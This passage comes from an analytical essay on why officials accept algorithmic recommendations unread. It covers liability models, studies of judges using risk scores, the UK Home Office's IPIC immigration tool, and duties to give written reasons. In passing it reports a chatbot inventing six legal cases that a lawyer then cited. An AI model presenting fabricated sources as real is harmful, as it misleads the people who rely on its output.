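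Albright suggests that judges may expect less political cover for leniency in racially mixed places. That would explain why the same recommendation had different effects across the state, even though one law introduced it everywhere on the same day. But mixed counties differ from others in many ways, and the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural. Whatever the cause, a ministry cannot assume that a uniform recommendation will protect all its officials equally. If caseworkers in one town expect newspapers to attack any mistaken payment, a recommendation to pay may protect them less than it protects colleagues elsewhere.

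### Operator liability and developer liability

The law can also decide who pays for a mistake. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) compares holding the operator, who uses an AI's output, liable for harm with holding the developer liable. In its model, the operator can take a safe action or a risky one, which is profitable but may harm other people. The AI advises whether the risky action is safe to take. The operator can put effort into supervising the AI, which sometimes reveals that the advice rests on unreliable information. If harm occurs, the operator also suffers a damaged reputation or a guilty conscience, whoever pays the compensation.

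Operator liability gives the operator the right incentive to supervise, because the operator then bears both the full harm and the effort of preventing it. In the checking model, this would raise the caseworker's s from 100 to the public's 500, making reading worth 20 to her. Under developer liability, the operator pays no compensation and risks only reputational damage.

When someone else is liable, operators can become reckless, but De Chiara and colleagues find that they can also become too cautious. An operator may foresee that they will have little reason to supervise the AI and that the resulting failures will hurt their reputation, and so may decline to use it at all.

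A simplified example shows both possibilities. An AI approves 60 designs, five of which are dangerous. An engineer earns 10 units from each design built and would build none without the AI's approval. Each dangerous design causes other people 110 units of harm. Checking takes 2 units of effort per design and leads the engineer to discard ten designs, including four of the dangerous ones. The developer sells the AI only if the price covers the compensation it expects to pay.

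| Engineer's reputational loss per dangerous design | Operator liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uses the AI and checks | Uses the AI without checking |
| 30 | Uses the AI and checks | Does not buy the AI |
| 60 | Uses the AI and checks | Uses the AI and checks |

Without checking, the engineer earns 600 before any losses. Checking reduces this to 380, because the engineer discards ten designs and spends 120 units of effort. If the developer is liable, an engineer with no reputation to lose therefore does not check. The developer expects to pay 5 × 110 = 550 and can charge up to 600, so the sale goes ahead and the engineer builds five dangerous designs instead of one.

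If the engineer loses 30 in reputation for each dangerous design, using the AI without checking is worth 450, which is less than the 550 that the developer must charge. Both would gain if the engineer could promise to check, but after the sale the engineer would do better by breaking the promise. If the engineer loses 60 for each dangerous design, checking is worth 320 and not checking is worth 300, so the engineer prefers to check even without liability.

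In the model of De Chiara and colleagues, operator liability is better than developer liability only when supervision is essential and the operator would not supervise otherwise. Buyers cannot observe how much a developer invests in accuracy, so only liability gives the developer a reason to invest. Once AI is accurate enough to use without supervision, developer liability is better because it encourages further improvement. Between these two cases, more accurate technology can make outcomes worse because operators stop supervising while supervision is still worthwhile. Better human supervisors can also make outcomes worse, since the developer may respond by investing less.

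De Chiara and colleagues also examine a compromise in which operators escape liability only if they have supervised the AI. This would reduce the need for operator liability, but a court would have to establish whether the operator had supervised the AI.

In public administration, the operator is usually the ministry, but an employee decides whether to read the file. Making the ministry liable for the full harm gives it a reason to want files read, but the caseworker reads more only if the ministry changes her workload, her incentives or the blame she faces. If a contract lets the ministry recover its losses from the software supplier, even the ministry has less reason to act. It could rationally save money by having staff spend less time reading if the supplier compensated it for the resulting errors, although those errors could still damage its political reputation.

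### When following the algorithm brings blame

Following an algorithm protects officials from blame only as long as other people consider it reasonable to have followed it. De Chiara and colleagues mention the New York lawyer who became infamous for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. Once a tool is known for such mistakes, using its output unchecked may look worse than making an honest error without it.

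In the checking model, if a scandal over wrongful refusals raised the caseworker's loss from a wrongly accepted recommendation from 40 to 160, reading would be worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 160 = 6.4 to her and she would start to read. Distrust alone might not be enough. If she came to believe that 8% of recommendations were wrong but was still as protected from blame as before, her loss would stay at 40 and reading would be worth only 2.6.

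De Chiara and colleagues' reputational concern works in this direction, as the example of the engineer with 60 at stake shows. There seems to be no direct evidence from officials, so it is unclear how often scandals make them read more or how long the effect lasts. Blame could also fall on the wrong cases. If auditors look only at decisions that a newspaper has already criticised, a caseworker may read those kinds of files closely and keep accepting the recommendations in the rest.

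Too much blame for following the algorithm biases the caseworker toward overriding it. If she loses 160 by wrongly accepting a recommendation and 100 by wrongly overriding one, she overrides whenever the chance that the recommendation is wrong is above 100/260, or 38%. She would then overturn some recommendations that she thinks are probably right, which would reduce what the public gains from her reading. To get caseworkers to read without biasing their decisions, a ministry would have to raise the loss from both mistakes together. At 160 for each, reading would be worthwhile and she would again override only when that chance is above 50%.

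## How far real officials defer

It is hard to find out how often real officials accept recommendations unread. The share of recommendations they accept is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor guide to whether they examine the evidence.

### What an acceptance rate leaves open

If the caseworker read every file, she would catch 80% of the errors and override 4% of the recommendations. A ministry comparing two offices might therefore see acceptance rates of 96% and 100%, although the first office examines every case and the second examines none. False alarms make acceptance rates an even less reliable sign of diligence, because a careless reader who overrides correct recommendations will look more diligent than a careful one.

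Officials also accept some recommendations that match what they would have decided without an algorithm. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a national survey of American judges by DeMichele and colleagues, in which 63% always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores and 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. At least 16% therefore usually decided in line with the tool without usually agreeing with it. They may have been saving effort, avoiding blame or doing what they thought the law required. The survey does not show how many of the others examined the case before agreeing.

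A better test compares decisions made with and without a recommendation. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, describes the first randomised field trial of this kind, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a common pretrial risk tool, followed them 70% of the time. Their rates of wrongly expecting or wrongly ruling out reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendation. The 70% figure does not measure how much judges relied on the tool, because judges without it would also have made many of the same decisions. The tool may still have changed some decisions, since good and bad changes could have cancelled out.

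Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can compare people just above and just below a cutoff. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, did this for a risk score that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences. The tool recommended "diversion" for offenders who scored below the cutoff, meaning probation or another sentence outside jail, or a short jail term for someone who would otherwise go to prison. Judges followed 44% of these recommendations. But compared with nearly identical offenders just above the cutoff, who had no recommendation, those just below it were only 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up.

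The gap between the two figures suggests that judges would have diverted many of the 44% anyway. The figures are not fully comparable, because some diverted offenders still went to jail and the 6 points apply only to borderline cases. In *Roadblock to Reform*, a brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that judges diverted 34% of eligible offenders before they had the tool and 33% afterwards.

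### What saved effort should look like

The checking condition leads to more specific predictions. One is that officials will accept more wrong recommendations when they are busy and fewer when they have more at stake. Another is that they will miss contrary evidence on page 30 of a file but act on the same evidence if it is in front of them, because noticing it then takes almost no effort. A third is that they will spend little time on cases where they accept the recommendation.

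How officials treat evidence they have already seen best shows whether they defer to save effort or because of strong automation bias. An official who is only saving effort has no reason to ignore a letter she has already read, unless she would be blamed more for overriding the recommendation than for following it.

Handling times are harder to interpret. The caseworker needs six minutes to read a file, so if she closes one after 20 seconds, she cannot have read it properly. But if a file was open for ten minutes, she may have been on the phone for part of that time. Overrides that result from reading should take longer on average than acceptances. If they don't, officials are probably overriding on a hunch or by a rule of thumb.

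### Contrary evidence on the same page

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested what people do when they can see the contrary evidence. Participants in three Dutch experiments imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a table with a personnel officer's brief written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. They read that the score was 95% accurate and, depending on random assignment, that it came from either an algorithm or human consultants. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which evidence to follow.

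| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they define as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert when the same evidence contradicts both. Few participants followed the score, whether it came from the algorithm or the consultants. Someone choosing at random would have dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher a third of the time, so participants were acting on the written evaluations. The difference between the algorithm and the consultants was significant only among the civil servants, who trusted the algorithm less.

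This is good evidence that civil servants do not automatically side with a computer, but much weaker evidence about unread files. The evaluations were a few lines long and sat beside the scores, so c was close to zero and the effort account also predicts that people would use them. The results might have differed if the evaluation had been in a 40-page personnel file. Participants also had nothing to lose, and it isn't obvious that they chose well, because anyone who believed the 95% figure had a reason to prefer the score to one personnel officer's opinion.

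The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm's score and 8.8% the consultants', a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that the scandal, rather than a general dislike of algorithms, had made the others wary.

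The experiment is some evidence that a scandal can weaken officials' trust in algorithms, but it does not show that they read more of the case material afterwards. In the scandal itself, tax employees checked the flagged applications by hand and could ask applicants for more information, but their checks did not protect the families.

### Judges who set the scores aside

Judges in Virginia also overrode recommendations that were easy to see. A ticked box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" appeared beneath the recommended sentence on the form, yet judges declined to follow it in 56% of cases. In a survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, only half of Virginia's judges always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38% relied mainly on their own experience. One judge likened using the tool to consulting a psychic.

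Judges could make many of these overrides without reading the case closely. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's risk score, more than the nine points for five or more previous spells in jail or prison, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Among offenders with the same score and the same recommended sentence, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted. A judge can depart from the tool for this reason knowing only the offender's age. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, often with a sentence the prosecutor has already negotiated, so a judge who departs from the tool by approving such a bargain may be deferring to the prosecutor.

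Judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac interpret as a sign that judges did not find them useful. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc fear that officials will instead defer more as they gain experience with algorithms. Both may be right, because Alon-Barkat and Busuioc are concerned with systems that perform well. Future offending is so hard to predict that even a risk score Stevenson and Doleac built explained less than 3% of the variation in it. Officials may learn to ignore a tool that weak, but they may stop examining the evidence if their tool is right 95% of the time.

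Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders affected judges in a way its designers had not intended. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence, while a low score left the recommendation unchanged. Yet after Virginia introduced the tool, people convicted of rape became about 5 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Stevenson and Doleac think low scores gave judges political protection for lighter sentences they already favoured, and several judges offered the same explanation. If so, these judges were not deferring to the tool, since it never recommended a lighter sentence.

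The 2018 brief compares Virginia with Kentucky. Albright found that Kentucky's recommendation of release without money bail initially changed judges' decisions. Within a couple of years, however, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who were released fell below its earlier level. The median Kentucky judge released only 37% of these defendants without money bail, overriding the recommendation about two thirds of the time. Some judges followed it in more than 70% of cases, and others almost never did. In Virginia, individual judges granted from about 20% to almost 70% of recommended diversions.

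All the judges in a state used the same tool, so differences in its accuracy are unlikely to explain why one judge followed it three times as often as another. Differences in their cases and in the local alternatives to jail may account for some of the gap. Stevenson and Doleac point to judges' incentives. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they have reason to fear a release that goes wrong. In New Jersey, where the governor appoints judges and supported reform, jail populations fell sharply after a new bail law that included a risk tool. That comparison is only suggestive, because the law also made many other changes.

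Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider literature that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies in which Viljoen and colleagues found small reductions in both incarceration and reoffending but rated more than half of the studies as seriously prone to bias. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice.

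The review also concludes that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance or "judges treating automated systems as cognitive shortcuts". This is fair for risk scores, but it does not show that judges examine the evidence in a case, because a judge can ignore an algorithm and simply follow the prosecutor. The same review reports research showing that judges take other shortcuts. In a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule that used only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of three quarters of participants.

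Overrides are not necessarily well informed either. The review describes research by Angelova and colleagues in which some of 62 judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or violent charges, which suggests they used relevant details. Judges who did worse than the algorithm tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct.

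### When following takes more work than ignoring

In the models, accepting a recommendation takes almost no effort. With the sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020, accepting a recommendation took more effort than ignoring it. If the tool rated an offender's risk as low or high, the words "Additional Information" appeared on the sentencing form, as a recommendation that the judge order a report on the offender's background. The report could take 60 days or longer. A judge could ignore the recommendation by carrying on as usual.

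Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that only two regularly consulted the risk tool. Neither could remember a case in which it had affected their decision to order a report. The state's sentencing commission likewise found that judges ordered reports about as often as before. The judges who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in risk tools than most of their colleagues, so the tool may have been even less popular among judges overall.

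Several judges did not know where on the form the recommendation appeared. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview, refusing to believe that their county used the tool. Nearly half found the reports unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little beyond what a judge could learn by talking to the offender. One judge objected to keeping someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so". Both an official who wanted to save effort and one who cared only about the offender would have ignored this tool.

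Besides effort, Pruss attributes the judges' behaviour to poor training, differing local habits about ordering reports, and public opposition that led the commission to remove the risk scores from the form. Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason, and most of the judges wanted more data when sentencing. In the models' terms, local habits and the removal of the scores made the recommendation less valuable, while poor training made it harder to find and understand.

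Judges may also ignore information that is easy to see if they think it irrelevant. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, gave eight American judges hypothetical cases with recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment. They then added explanations of how the recommendation would change if, for example, the defendant had one fewer conviction. The designers had hoped that judges would use these explanations to assess how reliable the tool was, but none of the explanations changed a decision. The judges at first mistook the changes for facts about the case. Once they understood that the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them because they saw their task as judging the actual defendant.

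### Where people do save effort

The strongest evidence that people defer to save effort comes from the maze experiments described earlier. In pilot studies, people working alone found the right exit 83.5% of the time, slightly more often than the simulated AI, so on average participants had no reason to think the AI was the better judge. In the experiment on rewards, each of 114 people solved half of the mazes for the small payment and half for the large one. The same people accepted fewer wrong suggestions for the large payment, which a fixed tendency to trust computers cannot explain.

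*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* also suggests why explanations had failed to reduce overreliance in earlier studies. In one study, participants answered questions about a text, and checking the AI's written explanation took about as much reading as the text itself, so the explanation saved them no effort. In the maze experiments, written step-by-step directions likewise failed to reduce overreliance compared with a suggestion alone. In another experiment, 76 participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations of difficult mazes.

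The researchers expected explanations to make less difference to people who enjoy demanding mental work, but found no sign of this in the hardest mazes. The reward experiment multiplied the payment by 50, far more than a ministry could. The models predict that the caseworker will start reading if her stake rises from 100 to 150, but the maze experiments don't show whether real officials would respond to so small a change.

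Evidence from officials is weaker but suggests the same thing. The patent examiners described earlier scrutinised applications less after promotions cut the time they had, and the recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on each application. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts about pretrial hearings. The hearings lasted between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, most commonly five minutes. One judge found risk scores most useful when he had hurried into court unprepared: "I don't have time to go through all the file". Another paid attention only to very high or very low scores. Many judges doubted the accuracy of the scores but still used them when they were short of time or information.

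These are judges' own accounts, and Esthappan did not measure how their decisions changed with their workload. The judges also described using the scores selectively for political reasons, for instance to justify a release that the victim opposed. In one court, Esthappan watched a judge decide six cases in half an hour, following a standard script. In the seventh, the judge interrupted the defence lawyer and detained a man with a low risk score because he had used a gun with an extended magazine. In her interview months earlier, she had said that the scores overlooked such weapons. She paid attention to what she considered dangerous, as the models predict when the stakes are high, but she needed no information beyond the charge.

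### How both patterns can fit one account

An official who wants to save effort has at least three options: accept the recommendation, examine the evidence, or ignore both and rely on a rule of thumb. Suppose her rule of thumb is right 92% of the time and the recommendation is right 95% of the time. If a right decision is worth 100 units more to her than a wrong one, following the recommendation is worth 3 units more than using her rule. She follows it if it is already on her screen, but relies on her rule if she has to log into another system, which takes 5 units of effort. If she has already read the file for another reason and her own judgment is right 97% of the time, following the recommendation instead would make her decisions worse.

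Whether officials defer should therefore depend on how much effort the evidence takes, how much effort the recommendation takes, and what they already know.

| Setting | Effort of taking in the other evidence | Effort of following the recommendation | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch school-board experiments | Very little | None | 5–12% followed the algorithm |
| Large mazes | A lot | None | Accepted more wrong suggestions than in small mazes |
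| Pretrial hearings without preparation | A lot | None | Some judges reported relying on scores |
| Sentencing in Pennsylvania | Little, as judges could question the offender | Ordering a report and waiting up to 60 days or more | 13 of 15 judges did not regularly consult the tool |

The table also suggests why research on judges may understate deference elsewhere. In court, lawyers summarise the evidence aloud, so a judge hears part of it even if she hasn't read the file. A benefits caseworker decides alone and learns only what she reads. A recommendation to refuse a claim also covers her whole decision, whereas a risk score leaves a judge to weigh punishment, deterrence and mercy. Both differences should make deference more common among caseworkers, but studies of judges cannot establish this.

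Virginia fits the idea that officials save effort less well. Judges could see the recommendation and following it took little work on the form, but they rejected it more often than not. The idea can explain this only with the added assumptions that the judges already knew the main facts, had aims that the score did not measure and sometimes lacked an alternative to jail. All three are plausible, and Stevenson and Doleac have evidence for the second. But because the idea needs these additions, Virginia is at most compatible with it and provides little support for it.

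### What would count against the account

An account that can explain both why officials follow algorithms and why they ignore them may be impossible to refute. If researchers can always say afterwards that the file was too long or the tool too awkward, the account predicts nothing. To test the account, researchers have to measure the effort involved before they look at the decisions, for instance by counting pages or timing how long it takes to find a document.

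A ministry could run such a test with practice files in which the recommendation is wrong. The employer's letter would be the first page in half of the files, where reading it takes 1 unit of effort, and on page 30 in the other half, where it takes 6. Reading the letter is worth 4 units to the caseworker, so the checking model predicts that she will correct 80% of the errors in the first group and none in the second. The difference would be smaller among real officials. If they corrected equally few errors in both groups, despite records showing that they had opened the first page, automation bias or fear of blame would be a better explanation than the effort of reading. Some pathologists dropped their own assessments when the AI disagreed, which suggests that automation bias sometimes plays a part.

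The account would also be in doubt if officials randomly assigned longer queues accepted no more wrong recommendations than their colleagues, or if more frequent audits did not make officials read more. If officials overrode recommendations as quickly as they accepted them, that would not refute the account, because they may be using rules of thumb. It would show, however, that overrides are a poor measure of whether officials examined the evidence.

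Some existing findings show that effort cannot be the whole explanation. In the second Dutch experiment, participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 8.6% of the time when she had a typically Dutch name and 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan one. The evidence was equally easy to read in both cases, so saved effort cannot explain the gap. The gap was only borderline significant, and it appeared whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants.

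The pattern was reversed among the civil servants, at 8.3% and 5.0%. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the benefits scandal had made them alert to discrimination, though some may have given the answer they thought acceptable. In Virginia, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black offenders than white offenders with similarly high risk scores and the same recommended sentence. Officials may therefore differ in whose cases they are willing to re-examine, and an average rate of deference would hide this.

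## Requiring written justifications

A ministry cannot see whether caseworkers have weighed the evidence, but it can require them to explain their decisions in writing. This is meant to make them check that a decision is right before they justify it. Whether it works depends largely on how hard it is to make up convincing reasons without opening the file.

### Reasons for overriding, accepting or both

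Let k_a be the effort of writing reasons for accepting a recommendation and k_o the effort of writing reasons for overriding one. A caseworker who accepts without reading has an expected loss of p·s + k_a. If she reads, she overrides a share p·q of the recommendations and accepts the rest, so her expected loss is

p·(1 − q)·s + c + p·q·k_o + (1 − p·q)·k_a.

Reading is therefore worthwhile for her if

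p·q·(s + k_a − k_o) ≥ c.

The table is for a case in which writing reasons takes 20 units of effort. In the last column, she has read the file, is unsure what it proves, and would lose 100 by either wrongly accepting or wrongly overriding the recommendation.

| Decisions that need reasons | What reading is worth to her (effort: 6) | She overrides if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
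| None | 4 | 50% |
| Overrides only | 3.2 | 60% |
| Acceptances only | 4.8 | 40% |
| Both | 4 | 50% |

None of these duties gets the official to read the file. A duty to explain acceptances adds 20 units of work when she accepts without reading, but it adds the same work when she reads the file and then accepts, as she does for 96% of recommendations. Reading spares her that work only in the 4% of cases where she finds an error.

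For an official to find reading the files worthwhile, writing reasons for accepting a recommendation would have to take 50 units more than writing reasons for overriding it. Over 1,000 files, she would then use 48,000 units writing reasons for 960 acceptances, while the public would gain 20,000 from the errors she caught. She would also override any recommendation with more than a 25% chance of being wrong, including many that were probably right.

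Requiring officials to explain only their overrides does the most damage where they already have cover. In the earlier example, cover led the caseworker to override only if the chance of an error was above 71%. If each override also requires 20 units of writing, that threshold rises to 86%.

### A reason to reject, none to accept

The Home Office has built this kind of lopsided duty into a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, or IPIC. The tool applies fixed rules to the records of people who may be liable to removal from the UK and recommends what immigration officials should do next. Privacy International, a London charity, spent a year pursuing documents about it under freedom of information law. Its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a formal complaint to the UK's data protection regulator, uses training manuals and other disclosures to describe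 how the tool works.

A caseworker can accept or reject each recommendation, and under some of the rules she can also put it on hold. She must explain her decision only if she rejects the recommendation. In the version for preparing removals, she picks an answer from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case". The Home Office redacted every option except "reason not listed", which comes with an optional comment box. She must also update other databases so that the tool doesn't recommend the same person again.

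In its October 2024 analysis *Automating the hostile environment*, Privacy International asks what would stop officials with heavy backlogs and targets from approving recommendations simply because it is less work. The complaint calls the duty to justify rejecting a recommendation, but not accepting one, a "design nudge". It argues that this duty is the wrong way round, because accepting is the choice likely to harm the person concerned and so deserves more scrutiny.

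That criticism of the design is fair, but the nudge is probably weak because choosing from a menu takes seconds. If rejecting took the benefits caseworker 2 units more effort than accepting, the value of reading to her would fall from 4 to 3.92, and her threshold for overriding would rise from 50% to 51%. She wouldn't read the file in either case. Kentucky's judges also had to give a short reason for overriding bail recommendations, and they still overrode them in more than half of cases.

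The nudge would be stronger if rejections attracted attention. Managers can produce reports of all activity in IPIC over a chosen period. If a caseworker expected each rejection to bring awkward questions, which she counted as a loss of 30 units, she would reject only above 65%. The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections, which makes such questions less likely but does not rule them out.

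Privacy International also objects to the time limits. In removal cases, a caseworker has 5 days to change an accepted recommendation and 20 days to change a rejected one. The charity argues that this discourages scrutiny, though it could make a careful official think harder about a choice that soon becomes final. The clearer problem is that a caseworker who receives new evidence on the tenth day can still change a rejection to an acceptance, but can no longer withdraw an acceptance within the tool.

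The explanations are meant to help find faults in the rules or the data, according to the Home Office's manuals. This is a sensible purpose, but explanations can reveal only the faults that caseworkers notice. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation without reading it writes no explanation, so the Home Office learns least about the errors that do harm.

Even the explanations the Home Office does collect may provide little information. In an evaluation of a pilot, it found that users chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the list. The same evaluation recorded a higher acceptance rate than under previous methods. Privacy International treats this as a sign that officials may be rubber-stamping recommendations, though better-targeted recommendations would also raise acceptances. Privacy International also quotes Jeremy Bloom, a solicitor at the law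 firm Duncan Lewis, as saying that officials sometimes accept IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons. Because the tool does not prompt them for reasons when they accept, the absence of reasons does not show whether they examined the evidence.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that later received the complaint, sets out the Home Office's defence in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The Home Office told the ICO that a person reviews every recommendation before a decision affects a migrant, and that it encourages staff to reject recommendations they think inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation does not by itself start any action, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework systems. The Home Office also maintains that IPIC only helps decide which cases to work on next. Privacy International replies that a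 recommendation to pursue removal, for example, leads towards the removal itself.

The regulator accepted the Home Office's account in November 2024, when it was ruling on whether the department could withhold documents. It did not rule on whether the department's use of the tool complied with data protection law. Privacy International filed a complaint on that question on 18 August 2025 and asked for an order to stop the processing. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was investigating. Privacy International's page on the case, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, records no decision. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for Open Rights Group, still listed IPIC among the tools that the Home Office was trialling or using.

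The ICO did reprimand the Home Office on 25 November 2026, but over a different system. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) concerns Helios, which replaced an older platform for border checks in October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. Under Helios, staff had to report errors to whoever owned the original data, but had no dedicated way to do so. In the first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records. In the checking model, officials in that position have a q near zero no matter how carefully they read. A ministry that wants officials to override wrong recommendations has to make overriding easy before it requires written reasons.

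### When blind reasons are harder to give

So far, reasons for accepting have taken the same effort whether or not the caseworker has read the file. A duty can work if they don't. A blind justification is one that an official composes without having examined the evidence. Let k_b be the burden of giving a blind justification for accepting, including the risk that someone rejects it, and k_e the burden of giving an informed one. Reading is now worthwhile for the caseworker if

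p·q·(s + k_e − k_o) + (k_b − k_e) ≥ c.

The first term is the familiar benefit of avoiding errors. The second is what she gains by having something true to write.

Suppose the official loses 12 units by writing a justification without reading the evidence, but only 5 by writing one after reading it, whether she accepts or overrides the recommendation. Reading is then worth 4 + 7 = 11 to her, well above the effort of 6. The requirement also gives her enough reason to read when following the recommendation partly shields her from blame. If she lost only 40 units by wrongly accepting a recommendation, reading would still be worth 1.6 + 7 = 8.6.

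The second term does not depend on the error rate p, so it doesn't shrink as the algorithm improves. A gap of 7 between reasons written without reading the file and reasons written after reading it gets the official to read at any error rate, because she needs its contents to write her reasons, whether or not the file contains an error.

The main defect of requiring written justifications is that it leads officials to read files that nobody needs them to read. In the table, each wrong decision is a public loss of 500 units, and each file a caseworker reads and writes about takes 11 units of her effort.

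| Wrong recommendations | What reading is worth to her under the duty | Public's loss per file without the duty | Public's loss per file with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 25 | 16 |
| 2.75% | 9.2 | 13.75 | 13.75 |
| 1% | 7.8 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 7.1 | 0.5 | 11.1 |

Requiring a written justification saves the public 9 units per file when the error rate is 5%, but at 1% it more than doubles the public's loss, because reading and writing take 11 units and prevent only 4 units of harm. The effort of writing raises the error rate at which the public breaks even from 1.5% to 2.75%.

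A ministry with accurate confidence scores could therefore require written reasons only when the algorithm is less than about 97% confident. It should require reasons more widely where mistakes are more serious. If a wrong decision caused 10,000 units of harm, requiring reasons would be worthwhile at any error rate above 0.14%.

### Someone has to read the reasons

Writing a justification is not inherently harder for an official who hasn't read the file. Such an official can write "The income register shows current employment, so the claim fails" in a minute. This is risky only if a reader might notice that the justification ignores the employer's letter.

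The 12 units in the example could consist of 2 for the two minutes it takes to write a blind justification and 10 for the expected penalty. Suppose a reviewer reads one justification in ten and recognises half of the blind ones among them, and a caseworker loses 200 units in rework and embarrassment when one is sent back. The expected penalty is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10. Informed reasons take five minutes to write because the caseworker has more to explain, and the reviewer always accepts them.

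If the reviewer stopped reading the justifications, the official would lose only 2 minutes by writing one without reading the file. Reading the file would then be worth 4 + (2 − 5) = 1 to her, less than with no duty to justify, because knowing its contents would only give her more to write. The public would lose 27 units per file instead of 25, since she would still spend 2 minutes inventing reasons.

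With a 5% error rate, reviewers would need to read only one justification in 20 to prevent this. However, they face the same temptation as the caseworker. Suppose reading a justification takes a reviewer 4 units and catching a blind one earns credit worth 40. Since the reviewer recognises only half of the blind ones, reading is worthwhile only if at least a fifth of all justifications are blind.

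If every caseworker read every file, reviewers would find nothing and stop checking. Caseworkers would soon notice and have less reason to read the files. If both groups did what was best for them, caseworkers would end up writing a fifth of justifications without reading the file, and reviewers would read one justification in 20. The ministry can avoid this by fixing the share of justifications that reviewers must read and choosing them at random, but it then has to keep paying for reviews that rarely find anything.

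Claimants could also read the written reasons, and they have the knowledge and motive to read them closely. A claimant told that the register shows a current job knows that the job has ended and that the employer's letter proves it. If written reasons raised the chance of someone discovering a wrongful refusal from 10% to 15%, the caseworker's stake would rise from 100 to 150. That would be enough to make her read the evidence, provided that blind and informed reasons took equally long to write.

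This works only if the affected person sees the reasons and can challenge them. According to Privacy International, the Home Office does not tell people that IPIC has processed their data, so they cannot point out what a recommendation did not account for. It also works only for decisions against the claimant, because people who receive a wrongful payment have little reason to complain about a poor explanation.

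### Visible and hidden effort

Courts and other outside reviewers have less information than a colleague with access to the file. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007), in *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, model an overseer that can block an agency's new regulation but cannot write one, much like an American court that can strike down a rule as arbitrary. The agency can improve a regulation through effort the overseer observes, such as compiling a detailed record, and through effort it does not observe, such as informal analysis. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson suggest that courts are fairly good at judging whether an agency has answered objections in reasonable-sounding terms, but worse at judging whether its science is sound.

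Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson model an agency that cares about the quality of regulation but dislikes effort. An overseer sees only some of this effort, infers from it how good the regulation is likely to be, and approves the regulation if it seems better than the status quo. In this model, review can raise quality, but the agency then puts too much effort into visible work and too little into hidden work.

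A simple example shows why. Suppose the quality of a regulation is twice the square root of the visible effort plus twice the square root of the hidden effort. The agency's net benefit from regulating is quality minus total effort, and its benefit from the status quo is zero. Left alone, the agency makes 1 unit of each kind of effort, which produces a quality of 4 and a net benefit of 4 − 2 = 2.

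If a court demands a quality of 5, the agency raises its visible effort to 2.25. It leaves its hidden effort at 1, since more of it would not impress the court. The regulation is better, but the agency uses 3.25 units of effort, when 3.125 units divided equally between visible and hidden effort would have achieved the same quality.

If the court demands a quality of 7, the agency would need 6.25 units of visible effort and its net benefit would be 7 − 7.25 = −0.25, so it gives up and the status quo remains. If the court could see both kinds of effort, the agency could reach 7 with about 6.1 units in total, and both the court and the agency would prefer the new regulation to the status quo. Review therefore raises effort when the standard is low enough to be worth meeting, but a higher standard can reduce effort to zero.

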